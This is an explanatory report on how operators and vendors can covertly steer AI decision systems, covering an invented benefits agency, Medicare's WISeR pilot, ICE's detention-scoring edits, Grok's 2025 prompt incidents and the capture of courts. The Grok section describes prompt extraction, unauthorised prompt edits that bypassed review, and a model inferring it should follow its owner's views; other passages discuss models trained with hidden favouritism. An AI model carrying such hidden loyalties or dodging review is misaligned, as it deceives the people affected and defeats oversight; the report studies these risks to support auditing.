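# Protecting AI decision systems from covert steering by their operators

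## What an AI decision system consists of and who can change it

An AI decision system is software that uses an AI model or a scoring formula to make or recommend decisions about people's cases. Its operator is the body that runs it, such as an agency, a court administration or a company. The operator often gets the model, which has been trained on data to produce answers, from a vendor that may keep updating it after the sale. Both the operator and the vendor can change how the system behaves, sometimes by altering just one sentence or one number. Covert steering means making such a change to favour certain outcomes or parties and concealing it from people entitled to know.

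These systems are spreading quickly through government. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 as high-impact, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), a law professor's proposal for bringing AI under administrative law.

### Where AI already decides cases or drafts decisions

One large example is WISeR, a pilot in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to ask in advance about 13 kinds of treatment if they want assurance that Medicare will pay. Private companies use AI to evaluate the requests and earn a share of the savings from those they turn down. *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, published by CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets limits on this arrangement: a clinician must review every refusal, the coverage criteria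 stay the same, and a company forfeits its payment for any refusal overturned on appeal.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one company, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Another, Innovaccer, had told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the rest was ready. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies early in the year about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals. In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

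In private arbitration, AI now drafts the decision. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties who argue on documents alone. The service is optional, and a human arbitrator must authorise each outcome (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The software, which runs on OpenAI's models, summarises both sides' papers, lists the claims and builds a timeline, and the parties then correct its mistakes. A human arbitrator edits the list of issues, the software analyses each one and drafts an award with reasons, and the arbitrator revises and signs the draft, according to Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* in The Verge. As of March 2026 the service had not issued an award, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

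Courts differ widely in how they use AI. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares three countries. In China, software finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. Brazilian courts build their own generative AI, while US courts have been more cautious. According to *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026), Quebec's judges may use generative AI to polish or translate text they have already written, but not to weigh evidence, reach an outcome or draft reasons.

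### One appeal, stage by stage

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 1,000 appeals a week from people it has refused, and its AI decision system grants half of them. One appeal comes from a warehouse worker with a back injury, who sends a letter and two medical reports.

Intake software turns her papers into text, picks out facts such as her region, diagnosis and representative, and places the case in a queue. The agency's IT staff or a contractor write these rules. They could send every appeal from one region, or every appeal prepared by a certain legal charity, to a queue with stricter settings. She gets a receipt with a reference number, which would look the same whichever queue her case went to.

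The system then searches a library of statutes, guidance and earlier decisions, and adds the passages that match her case to the model's input. Policy staff maintain the library and can remove a guidance note that helps people with back injuries, or rank old refusals above old grants. If her decision letter cites sources, a good lawyer may notice that the usual note is missing, but the letter will not list what the search left out.

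The model in this agency is a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Before each case it receives a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in plain English. One sentence in the prompt might require the model to give full weight to a report from the claimant's own doctor. Anyone with editing rights can change "full" to "limited" in a minute, and the new wording applies from the next appeal. Nobody outside the agency sees the prompt unless the agency publishes it or someone tricks the model into revealing it. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how observers tricked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, into revealing its prompt, and how the company blamed an employee who had "pushed the change without asking".

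The vendor controls the model and can retrain it, swap in another under the same product name, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. The agency may also train the model further on its own past decisions. An auditor can read an entire prompt but can't read a model the same way, because it consists of billions of numbers, and someone could train it to pursue a goal its users don't know about. Curl and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot independently check what a company tells them about the values in its model, and that subtle manipulation is far easier to introduce than to detect.

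The model scores the warehouse worker's evidence 63 out of 100 for how well it meets the legal test. The agency grants appeals that score 60 or above, so she wins. If a manager raises the threshold to 65, she loses, along with everyone else who scores from 60 to 64. If 40 of the week's appeals fall in that range, grants drop from 500 to 460, and over a year about 2,080 people lose a benefit they would have had. Other systems have no score and pick from a list of permitted outputs, such as "grant", "refuse" or "refer to an officer". An operator can steer those systems just as effectively by deleting an item from the list, as US immigration officials did with software that advises on detention. Either change takes one line in a settings file, and outsiders would notice it only if they were watching the totals.

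Last, an officer looks at the draft decision and signs it. With ten officers on 40-hour weeks, each has about 24 minutes per appeal. Managers set that pace, and they choose what the officer's screen shows and whether an officer who departs from the draft has to justify it in writing. If managers required written reasons for grants but not for refusals, they would push results towards refusal without changing the model or its prompt. The officers would know about the rule, but the claimant wouldn't.

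The system's configuration consists of the routing rules, the library, the prompt, the filters and the threshold or list of outputs. A minister or other political superior will rarely have a login to any of it. They act through other people instead, by giving the head of the agency an order, hinting about next year's budget or having a clause put in the vendor's contract. Tracing an edit to the person who made it may therefore lead only to a junior engineer who was following instructions.

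### Steering everyone, a class of cases or one party

A change is much easier to catch when it affects many people. Raising the threshold from 60 to 65 applies to everyone. If each appeal had a 50% chance of being granted, the weekly number of grants would typically vary by about 16 in either direction by chance alone, so anyone with the figures could easily see a fall of 40 that lasted a few weeks.

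Steering a class of cases is harder to detect. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 appeals concern back injuries, and a new line in the prompt cuts their success rate from 50% to 40%. The agency now grants 495 appeals a week instead of 500, which is well within the usual variation. To notice the change, someone would have to think of counting back injuries separately, and cases can be grouped in many ways, such as by region, diagnosis, employer, law firm or language.

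An instruction about a named party changes only one or a few results, so statistics on the whole caseload are of little use for detecting it. The party might be the claimant, or an employer who would have to pay if she won. Curl and colleagues give a commercial example in which a developer could train a model to interpret contracts and statutes in favour of Musk, Tesla and SpaceX in their many lawsuits without anyone detecting it. Investigators would need a record of every edit, or would have to run the same case again with the name changed.

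The difficulty reverses for anyone who can read the configuration. A threshold of 65 looks perfectly innocent on the page, and a reader has to know that it used to be 60, and why it moved. A prompt with a claimant's name in it needs no explaining. (A favour that somebody has trained into the model, of course, is on no page at all.)

### Covert steering and lawful policy

Agencies often change their standards, as they should. A new government may want to make a benefit harder to get, and if the law leaves it that choice, writing the choice into the software is ordinary administration. Three questions help distinguish this from covert steering. Did someone with the legal power to make the change authorise it? Did the operator disclose it to those entitled to know? Does it apply a general rule, so that anyone in the same position gets the same treatment?

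A change that passes on all three counts is lawful policy, however harsh. A technician who raises the threshold on a private whim fails on authority, even if they tell the whole office. A minister who publicly orders a grant for a friend fails on generality and probably breaks the law, but does not act covertly. Concealment makes steering covert, and it also keeps people from discovering the other two faults.

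Steering can be hard to distinguish from error. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that employees of the US Department of Veterans Affairs have said an automated tool for speeding up claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. A mistake is unintentional, so it is not steering. But a refusal letter looks the same in both cases, and an operator caught steering would presumably claim it was a bug.

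WISeR is a useful test of the three questions because the answers differ between its payment terms and its software. The payment terms reward refusals, and EFF found that a low quality score costs a company only 5 to 10% of its payment. But a federal agency set those terms and published the method, which covers every company in the pilot, so people can contest the incentive openly, as the Senate did. The public knows very little about the AI systems the companies use. A company could earn more by making its software slightly stricter, without any change to the published coverage criteria. The released records don't show that any company has done this. CMS audits might detect such a change, but a patient couldn't detect it from a refusal.

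In one hard case, the minister responsible for the invented benefits agency has the legal power to set the standard of proof in appeals and signs an order raising it. The order treats every claimant alike. The agency raises its threshold from 60 to 65, and the minister never publishes the order.

The minister's lawyers could reasonably argue that the order is internal guidance and that publishing a cut-off invites people to tailor their evidence to it. American law offers them some support, because the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* that courts may not require more public consultation on changes to interpretive rules than the statute does.

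But the warehouse worker, who scored 63, lost her benefit under a standard she could not read. She cannot sensibly challenge a standard she doesn't know exists. She and any tribunal that reviews the refusal are entitled to know what she has to prove. The unpublished order is therefore covert steering, although the minister had every right to raise the standard, and publishing the order would have made it lawful policy. The worry about gaming justifies less secrecy than the lawyers want, because the agency could publish the standard in words and show the exact number only to the tribunal and the auditors.

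Caputo would treat such an update as an amendment to the rule itself. Under this proposal, which is not current law, an agency would have to give notice and explain the expected impact whenever an update materially changed the approval rate, the factors that drive decisions or the treatment of different groups. On this view, *Perez* does not prevent such a duty, because the duty would apply only to updates that change the rule's substance. It would cover the minister's order and probably the line about back injuries. It would likely miss an edit that favours a single named party, because such an edit would hardly change any of those measures.

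### Why courts protect the decider, and what AI alters

Courts faced this problem long before software. Judges depend on others for their salaries, buildings and staff, often on a government that is also a party to many of their cases. If the government could cut the pay of judges who ruled against it, it could pressure them to rule in its favor. The US Constitution therefore gives federal judges tenure and forbids Congress to reduce their pay while they serve. These rules protect judicial independence, which Lee explains as freedom from outside influence of any kind, whether from government, lawmakers or the two sides in the case. When such protection fails for long enough, the result is capture, in which a court or agency is lastingly diverted from its legal purpose.

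AI tools reopen the question because someone other than the judge administers them. In England, the Ministry of Justice, part of the executive, plans to trial AI assistants that analyse case material and do legal research for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases, Scottish Legal News' *England* reported in June 2026. In October, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its principles are that AI should support judicial decisions without replacing them and must safeguard judicial independence. The statement also guides senior judges who work with the courts service and the ministry on adopting AI.

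Curl and colleagues reject the common comparison between a law clerk and an AI tool that researches and drafts for a judge. Judges vet, hire and employ their clerks, whereas a company controls a commercial model and can alter it at any time.

Replacing officers with an AI system also makes covert steering easier. Suppose the benefits agency had no AI, and twenty officers decided 50 appeals each. A minister who secretly wanted fewer grants would have to pressure most of the twenty, and any of them could refuse, resign or tell a journalist. With the AI system, one edit affects all 1,000 appeals. Because every appeal goes through a copy of the same model, a second opinion from another copy will mostly repeat the first one's bias, and an appeal panel that relies on the same system provides little check. A model also can't resign. Its output might include an objection to an instruction, but the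 operator decides who sees that output and can switch to a model whose output contains no objection.

Caputo counts the same uniformity as an advantage, because a correction to an algorithm applies to every case it handles. When a court corrects one biased official among thousands, the others carry on as before, and perhaps that official does too. This is a fair point, and an auditor can also run one appeal through the software twice with a single word changed, which nobody can do with a human judge. But the operator holds the prompt, its earlier versions and the machine, so the auditor can run this test only if someone has the power to make the operator give access.

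## Two recorded cases: the US immigration detention tool and Grok

Outsiders have reconstructed two cases of changed software in some detail. In one, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people for immigration violations, removed "release" from the recommendations its software could make. In the other, xAI staff changed the instructions of the company's chatbot, Grok, several times in 2025. The public didn't learn of the ICE edit for a year, while Grok's users noticed its strange answers within hours.

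### How the detention tool scored people

ICE has 48 hours after an arrest to decide whether to hold someone during their deportation case. The law requires detention for some people, including those with certain convictions. ICE can detain anyone else, release them, or set a bond of at least $1,500 for their release. Federal regulations require ICE to make an individual decision based on the risk that the person is dangerous or will miss later hearings.

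From early 2013, officers across the country used a scoring program called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help make this decision. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) made its rules public for the first time. In the first version, a recent conviction added 2 points to the danger score for a minor offence and up to 7 for the most serious. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added 7 even without a conviction, and so did suspected gang membership. A total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

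Each tie to the country took points off a person's flight score. For example, a man with no criminal record might live with his family (−1), have an American wife (−2), have been at the same address for a year (−1) and have a lawyer (−1). His total of −5 would be just low enough for a low flight risk. Without the lawyer, he would score −4, a medium risk.

The program then looked up the two levels in a grid. If both were low, it recommended release. If either was high, it recommended detention with the option of bond and suggested an amount. For other combinations, it made no recommendation and left the decision to a supervisor. So the program recommended release for the man with the lawyer, but without the lawyer it would have sent his case to a supervisor. In every case, an officer could disagree with the program and say why, and a supervisor made the final decision.

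At first, ICE staff often departed from the program's recommendations. Soon after the national rollout, the program recommended release for 0.8% of people and detention without bond for 47%, while supervisors released 10% and detained 76% without bond.

### The edits of 2014 and 2015

In January 2014 ICE headquarters rewrote the scoring and told its field offices that supervisors should need to override the program less often. Evans and Koulish found that the new rules raised the score for a recent drug possession conviction from 2 points to 4 and lowered the ceiling for "low danger" from 4 points to 3. Someone whose only offence was drug possession therefore moved from low to medium danger and could no longer be recommended for release. Either change alone would have left that person in the low band, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could have approved both.

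Some of the 2014 edits made the tool more lenient. Petty theft counted for fewer points, family ties counted for more, and the tool began recommending release for people with low danger and medium flight risk. But Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based any of the changes on what people did after release. They asked for the data behind the scores and received none.

ICE made the next large edit in February 2015, after President Obama announced that enforcement would focus on people with criminal records and on recent arrivals. Anyone who had entered without permission after 1 January 2014 now received 14 flight points, enough to be rated a high flight risk whatever their ties. A lawyer, a work permit or a pending appeal no longer counted. ICE also removed bond from the program's outputs, so it could recommend only release, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor.

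### The removal of "release" in June 2017

On 5 June 2017 ICE removed release as well. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) provides the best estimate of the effect, comparing decisions just before that date with decisions just after it. The people ICE arrested in early June were presumably much like those it arrested in late May, so the edit probably caused any sudden change in outcomes that day. Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%.

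After the edit, the program recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, yet officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse an officer's decision to release someone. Before the edit, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Hausman knows of no criminal court where judges defer so completely to a recommendation to detain, and suggests that ICE officers may do so because, unlike judges, they answer to a boss.

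On the same day, ICE made a less noticed change that cut the share of cases the program referred to a supervisor by two-thirds. Referrals came with no recommendation, so a supervisor could release someone without having to justify an override. Referral probably helped detainees more than the "release" recommendation, which had always been rare and which officers usually rejected. Hausman can't say how much each change contributed, because ICE also altered the flight scores at the same time. The data lack demographic details, so the study could not show whether the edit affected some nationalities or races more than others.

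### What the New York figures measure

The most quoted numbers come from New York, and press and court accounts have mixed them up. They go back to NYCLU's *Class Petition for Writ of Habeas Corpus and Class Complaint* (2020), with which the New York Civil Liberties Union and a public defenders' office, The Bronx Defenders, opened a lawsuit against ICE. The complaint contains three different rates:

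- Among people whom ICE itself rated low-risk, it released about 47% from 2013 to June 2017, and 3% from then until September 2019.
- Among all the people arrested, it released or set bond for about 40% in 2013 and 2014, and released fewer than 2% from mid-2017 to September 2019.
- Among detainees who eventually got a bond hearing, immigration judges granted bond to about 40%.

The Intercept reported the first pair of rates in inverted form, as a rise from 53% to 97%, and described them as the algorithm's recommendations, but they reflect ICE's actual decisions. The last rate is a useful check on the others because it suggests that ICE was holding many people whom a judge would release.

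Both before-and-after comparisons also make June 2017 look more decisive than it was, because one treats 2013 to mid-2017 as a single period and the other omits 2015 and 2016. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) uses the same records, obtained from NYCLU, to count final decisions by year. It excludes people whom the law required ICE to detain.

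| Year | Detained without bond | Bond set | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 59.8% | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| 2014 | 59.6% | 14.3% | 26.1% |
| 2015 | 91.6% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 2016 | 94.5% | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| 2017 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| 2018 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Most of the fall came in 2015, under Obama, when ICE removed bond. Part of it may reflect a different mix of people, since new priorities directed officers towards those with criminal records and the number of decisions halved. But the mix can't explain all of it. Among people rated low on both danger and flight risk, who had the best claim to release, the share ICE detained without bond rose from 35% in 2014 to 76% in 2015. It dropped to 61% in 2016, then rose sharply around the time of the 2017 edit, to 86% in 2017 and 96% in 2018.

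### Officers who objected, and software that followed them

Officers' disagreement with the program helps explain why ICE kept editing it. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the program. Officers objected more often when it rated someone a low danger than a high danger. Under one early version, they objected in 33% of low-danger cases and 18% of high-danger cases. Under the last version, the rates were 20% and 2%.

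These objections depended on more than the facts of each case. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over the surrounding weeks, officers objected in 26% of low-danger cases on average, but the rate reached 44% the day after the endorsement and 53% the day after that, although the program had not changed. The jump faded quickly, and the endorsement seems to be the only plausible cause.

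ICE judged the program partly by how often staff overrode it, so officers could change its rules by overriding it. The headquarters memo is direct evidence of this for the 2014 edit, because it said the new scoring would bring the program closer to the decisions officers were already making. The evidence for 2017 is weaker. Koulish and Evans show that New York supervisors overrode the program in about 15% of low-danger cases in February 2017 and almost 40% in May, and that the rate dropped as soon as the June version arrived. They conclude that officers "trained" the algorithm. But the new administration had told staff in February to treat all violations alike, and that instruction could have caused both the overrides and the edit.

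Either way, the override rate was a poor measure of quality. It fell after June 2017 because the program stopped recommending something officers disliked. A manager who looked only at that number would have concluded the software had improved.

### How the edits came to light

Detainees had almost no chance of finding out, because ICE gave them a form stating that it had decided to hold them, without their scores or the program's recommendation. Evans and Koulish report that ICE also kept the result from detainees' lawyers and from the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions. The secrecy also hid mistakes. The program treated a removal charge for violating a protection order as one that required detention, although Congress had never made detention mandatory for that charge, and the error may have affected thousands of people.

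The researchers asked for the rules in the autumn of 2014. ICE answered that it had no records on how the program measured risk. The researchers sued, and the two sides signed a settlement on 19 January 2017, the day before Trump took office. Even then, the researchers had to press ICE to hand over what it had agreed to provide. Reuters journalists looked into the program because so few people were being released, and reported the removal of "release" on 20 June 2018. NYCLU also had to sue ICE to get the New York data. The first full public account of the removal of bond appeared in 2020, five years after it happened.

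NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders filed *Velesaca v. Decker* in February 2020, arguing that ICE's New York office was detaining virtually everyone without the individual decision the law requires. Judge Hellerstein wrote in his opinion in the case, *Velesaca v. Wolf*, that the government's main answer was that no such policy existed. He granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020, 15 days after the plaintiffs asked for it, with COVID-19 adding to the urgency. The plaintiffs later accused ICE of defying court orders and keeping the policy. The case ended in a court-approved settlement, which The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* describes as securing a fair assessment for everyone ICE arrests in New York.

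That result may not have lasted. In March 2025 lawyers told the court that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). If the lawyers' figures are right, the practice did not depend on which party held the White House, since most of that period fell under President Biden.

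### Was it lawful policy?

ICE has a serious defence. It could argue that the June edit only carried out a public order, and that officers and supervisors still made every final decision. Trump's executive order of January 2017 and two later memos from the homeland security secretary, John Kelly, had told officers to enforce the law against everyone, whatever their record.

The edit applied to everyone, so it passes the test of generality. It only partly passes the test of authority. A president can decide whom ICE should pursue first, but the regulations still required an individual judgment of danger and flight risk before ICE held someone, and neither the order nor the memos changed them. The edit fails the test of disclosure. The executive order was public, but nobody could learn from it that the software could no longer recommend release. Neither the detainees nor the judges who reviewed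 their detentions knew. The edit was therefore covert steering by this report's definition, as was the removal of bond under Obama, which also followed a public announcement that didn't mention it.

The argument about final decisions has some force in New York. Supervisors there were already rejecting many recommendations of release before June 2017, and an office determined to detain everyone could have done so with the old software. Nationally it is much weaker, because Hausman found that releases halved when the software changed. And in New York, according to NYCLU, the office departed from a recommendation to detain in fewer than 1% of cases after the edit. ICE's officers had the legal power to decide, but they rarely used it against the program. (Experiments on when people defer to software come later, with human review.)

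### Grok's prompt in 2025

Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. In February 2025, within days of a new version's launch, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI, and xAI removed the instruction. If Babuschkin's explanation is true, as it may well be, one employee could change the live instructions of a product with millions of users without anyone else's approval.

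In another incident on 14 May, Grok began to answer questions about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around xAI's review process for such changes. The company did not name the person or explain how they had done it.

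This time the company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI kept the first promise, at least in part. In early July readers of the published prompt saw a new line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line and switched off the replies. On 12 July it gave a different explanation: an update to other code, which ran before the bot's prompt, had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering.

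Nobody reading the published prompt could have known which instructions the live bot was receiving. xAI's other two promises, new review checks and a monitoring team, look worse. xAI did not claim that anyone had bypassed review in July, so either reviewers approved the update or the new checks did not cover that code. The monitoring team, if it was in place, did not stop the posts for most of a day. xAI blamed old code for the July incident, after blaming an employee in February and May.

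Later that month users noticed that the next version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, had inferred that it should look up what the company or Musk thought. xAI then added a line to the prompt to stop this. The prompt had contained no instruction to run these searches, so a log of every prompt edit would not have explained the behaviour.

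Musk did not need secrecy, and a rule that employees need approval does little to restrain the person who gives it. In July he publicly called one of Grok's answers idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times later reported that the next day's version gave a different answer.

The Grok incidents show how easy it is to steer a language model. They aren't evidence of how often agencies steer decisions, because Grok is a chatbot that doesn't decide anyone's benefits or liberty, and xAI was free to give it political opinions. The benefits agency's prompt is the same kind of text as Grok's, so an employee with the same access could add a line about back injuries. The agency's director could blame a member of staff, as Babuschkin did, and a claimant would have no way to check.

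### Why one took a year and the other took hours

The size of the change doesn't explain the difference. Evans and Koulish put the program's caseload at 350,000 people a year or more, about 6,700 a week. If Hausman's rates hold for that whole group, about 670 people a week were released before the edit and about 335 after it. Chance alone would rarely move the earlier figure by more than 50, so anyone with the weekly totals could have seen the drop within two weeks. ICE had the totals but did not publish them. It needed an outside body with a right to see the release figures and to be told of every change to the program's outputs. The immigration judges would have been obvious people to tell.

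Grok's replies on X were public, and the May instruction was so clumsy that it surfaced in conversations about baseball. The missing safeguard was a technical lock to prevent any one person from putting a new prompt into use alone. xAI had a review rule, but the employee in May went around it.

The benefits agency's case is much closer to ICE's than to Grok's. The agency sends each decision to one claimant in a private letter, so a claimant who loses has no other letters to compare it with. The five people a week who lost their benefit because of the line about back injuries would have no reason to suspect it.

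## How courts and agencies have been captured

ICE's officers had the legal power to overrule their software, but they answered to the headquarters that edited it. Governments and industries have long steered human decision-makers through the same kind of dependence. They choose who decides, punish people for decisions they dislike, cut decision-makers' staff, or supply the information they rely on.

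### What counts as proof

Capture is the lasting diversion of a court or agency from its legal purpose. Most research on it concerns industries and their regulators. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say it occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They accept that trade unions or other groups can do the same, and the definition needs only a small change to cover a government that captures its own courts.

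Carpenter and Moss set three conditions for proving capture. The accuser must define the public interest in terms that evidence or argument could refute. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards a special interest, and that the group sought this shift deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. A motive doesn't prove capture, and neither does a benefit, because almost every rule benefits somebody. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the new railway regulator, and predicted that the regulator would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but a prediction doesn't show that capture happened.

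The conditions are strict because people use the word "capture" loosely. Critics often call an agency captured when they dislike its policy, and then demand its abolition. Brookings' *What is regulatory capture?*, a review of the book, calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea". This objection is strongest where people disagree about what the public interest is. It is weaker for courts and benefits offices, because a statute defines who should win and usually requires the decider to judge each case on its facts. Carpenter and Moss also concede that their conditions will miss some real capture, and anyone protecting a system can't wait for proof of intent.

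### Appointments in Poland and Iceland

After Poland's Law and Justice party won the 2015 election, it began its capture of the courts with appointments. Its president and parliament kept three lawfully elected judges off the Constitutional Tribunal and gave their seats to others. A 2017 law let parliament, instead of judges, choose the 15 judges on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates new judges. Another gave the justice minister six months to replace the heads of courts without giving reasons, and he replaced about 150 presidents and vice-presidents. In 2018 the party lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of its judges at once if the European Union's top court had not intervened.

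Most of this was in published laws, so nobody had to discover it, but it was still hard to undo. The party lost power in 2023, and the next parliament passed a bill to let judges elect the council again. President Duda, the party's ally, sent the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it, so the first court the party had captured could block repairs to the other institutions.

A smaller case in Iceland produced the legal test for such appointments. In 2017, an independent committee scored 33 candidates for the country's new 15-judge Court of Appeal and recommended the top 15. The justice minister dropped four of the 15, numbers 7, 11, 12 and 14 in the ranking, and chose numbers 17, 18, 23 and 30 instead, saying the committee had given too little weight to judicial experience.

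Each candidate she added had scored higher for judicial experience than anyone she dropped, so her reason explained those eight names. It did not explain why she kept two candidates who had scored zero on that measure and passed over one who had scored 9.5. The committee's chairman had warned against changing the weights after people had applied, and her legal advisers had told her to justify each change. Parliament then approved all 15 names in one vote, although the law required a separate vote on each.

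The new court upheld Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson's criminal conviction with the 18th-ranked candidate on the bench. He argued that he had not had a "tribunal established by law", which the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020) sets out three steps for deciding such a claim:

1. Did the appointment clearly break national law? The court normally accepts the national courts' answer. Even an appointment that followed the rules may fail if the result defeats the purpose of the right.
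2. Did the breach concern a fundamental rule of the procedure, so that the government could gain more influence over the choice than the law allowed? Technical slips don't count.
3. Did the national courts review the breach properly and put it right?

Iceland failed all three. Its Supreme Court had found that the minister broke the law, yet upheld the conviction, partly because the appointments had "become a reality" when the president signed them. The European judges did not order Iceland to reopen every similar case, and they accepted that such challenges weaken over time. The minister had resigned in 2019, after the European court's first ruling against Iceland.

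It was enough for the court that the minister's conduct gave people good grounds to suspect political motives, even though the court did not find that she had acted on them. Ástráðsson therefore won a case that would have failed Carpenter and Moss's condition on intent. The court's approach is more useful for protecting an AI decision system, because an auditor can check whether a change skipped a required step without proving why somebody made it.

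Verfassungsblog's *A New Nail in the Coffin for the 2017 Polish Judicial Reform* (2020) noted the next day that the ruling cast doubt on decisions by judges nominated by Poland's new council. In 2021 the court applied the test to Poland and found that the Supreme Court's new disciplinary chamber was not a tribunal established by law.

### Removals from the US immigration courts

US immigration judges and the Board of Immigration Appeals, which reviews their decisions, work for the Justice Department. The attorney general appoints them, although the same government is trying to deport the people whose cases they decide. In February 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft proposed to clear a large backlog by halving the board and letting single members decide most appeals, which panels of three had usually heard.

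According to the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed*, the board's rulings without any explanation rose from 9% of decisions in February to 38% in March, months before the new rules took effect on 25 September. In October the board rejected 86% of appeals, compared with 59% a year earlier. The lawyers' association AILA reported that the cut reduced the board from 23 members to 11 and that appellants' success rate fell from one in four to one in ten.

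Ashcroft's choice of whom to remove also mattered. Immigration Courtside's *Courtside History* (2018), by a former board member who lost his own seat, calls the cut a purge. It republishes a 2004 study in which Peter Levinson compared voting records and found that Ashcroft had removed members who tended to rule for immigrants. But members also had less time per case and no colleagues to persuade, so the effects of the removals and the faster procedure can't be separated in the figures. GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed in 2008 that the backlog had shrunk and that decisions in favour of asylum seekers were more than 50% lower in the four years after the changes.

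Many people who lost before the board turned to the federal courts, whose judges have life tenure. AILA estimated that people appealed about 25% of board decisions, which tripled the number of immigration appeals in those courts. The law professor Stephen Legomsky noted in *Deportation and the War on Independence* (2006) that federal judges had criticised the board unusually sharply. The judges could correct errors in the cases that reached them, but they could not restore the board's lost members. Later administrations gradually enlarged the board again, to 28 members according to Immigration Courtside's *BIA Expands to 28 Appellate Judges!* In February 2025 the attorney general cut it once more, and a year later the board announced plans to decline most appeals, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

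This time the removals have also reached the immigration judges who hear cases first. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges, has counted at least 130 dismissals between January 2025 and June 2026. At least 721 immigration judges were in office in January 2025. Satterthwaite says in *Key Trump Deportation Strategies* that the dismissed judges generally got an email on a Friday afternoon that gave no individual reason.

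The dismissals appear to be linked to how often judges granted asylum. Of the 78 dismissed judges with published asylum figures, 68% had granted asylum more often than both the national average and their own court's average. The groups hired in April and July 2023 allow a fairer comparison because the same administration appointed all of them within a few months. Of the 24 dismissed judges from those groups with asylum figures, 14 were above both averages. Of the 20 who kept their jobs, 15 were below both.

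Most of the immigration judges who stayed also deny asylum more often than they did. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), by a nonprofit that analyses government records, tracked 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and the increase averaged 33 percentage points. Katz's *Deportations Are Spiking. Judges Say Their Hands Are Being Forced* (2026) reports that judges blame the firings, and one dismissed judge said colleagues were ruling in ways meant to keep their jobs.

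Fear probably doesn't fully explain the drop in asylum grants. Judges granted asylum in 5.5% of cases in June 2026, but the rate had already fallen from more than 50% to 32% under President Biden. TRAC also notes that government policy and the mix of cases affect each judge's figures.

Replacing some officers can also change how those who stay decide cases. Suppose the invented benefits agency still had twenty human officers, each deciding 50 appeals a week, and that ten of them granted 60% and ten granted 40%, for a total of 500 grants a week. If the agency replaced five of the generous officers with strict ones who granted 40%, grants would fall to 450. If the other five generous officers then became afraid and granted only 50%, grants would fall to 425, and a third of the total reduction would have come from officers the agency had not replaced.

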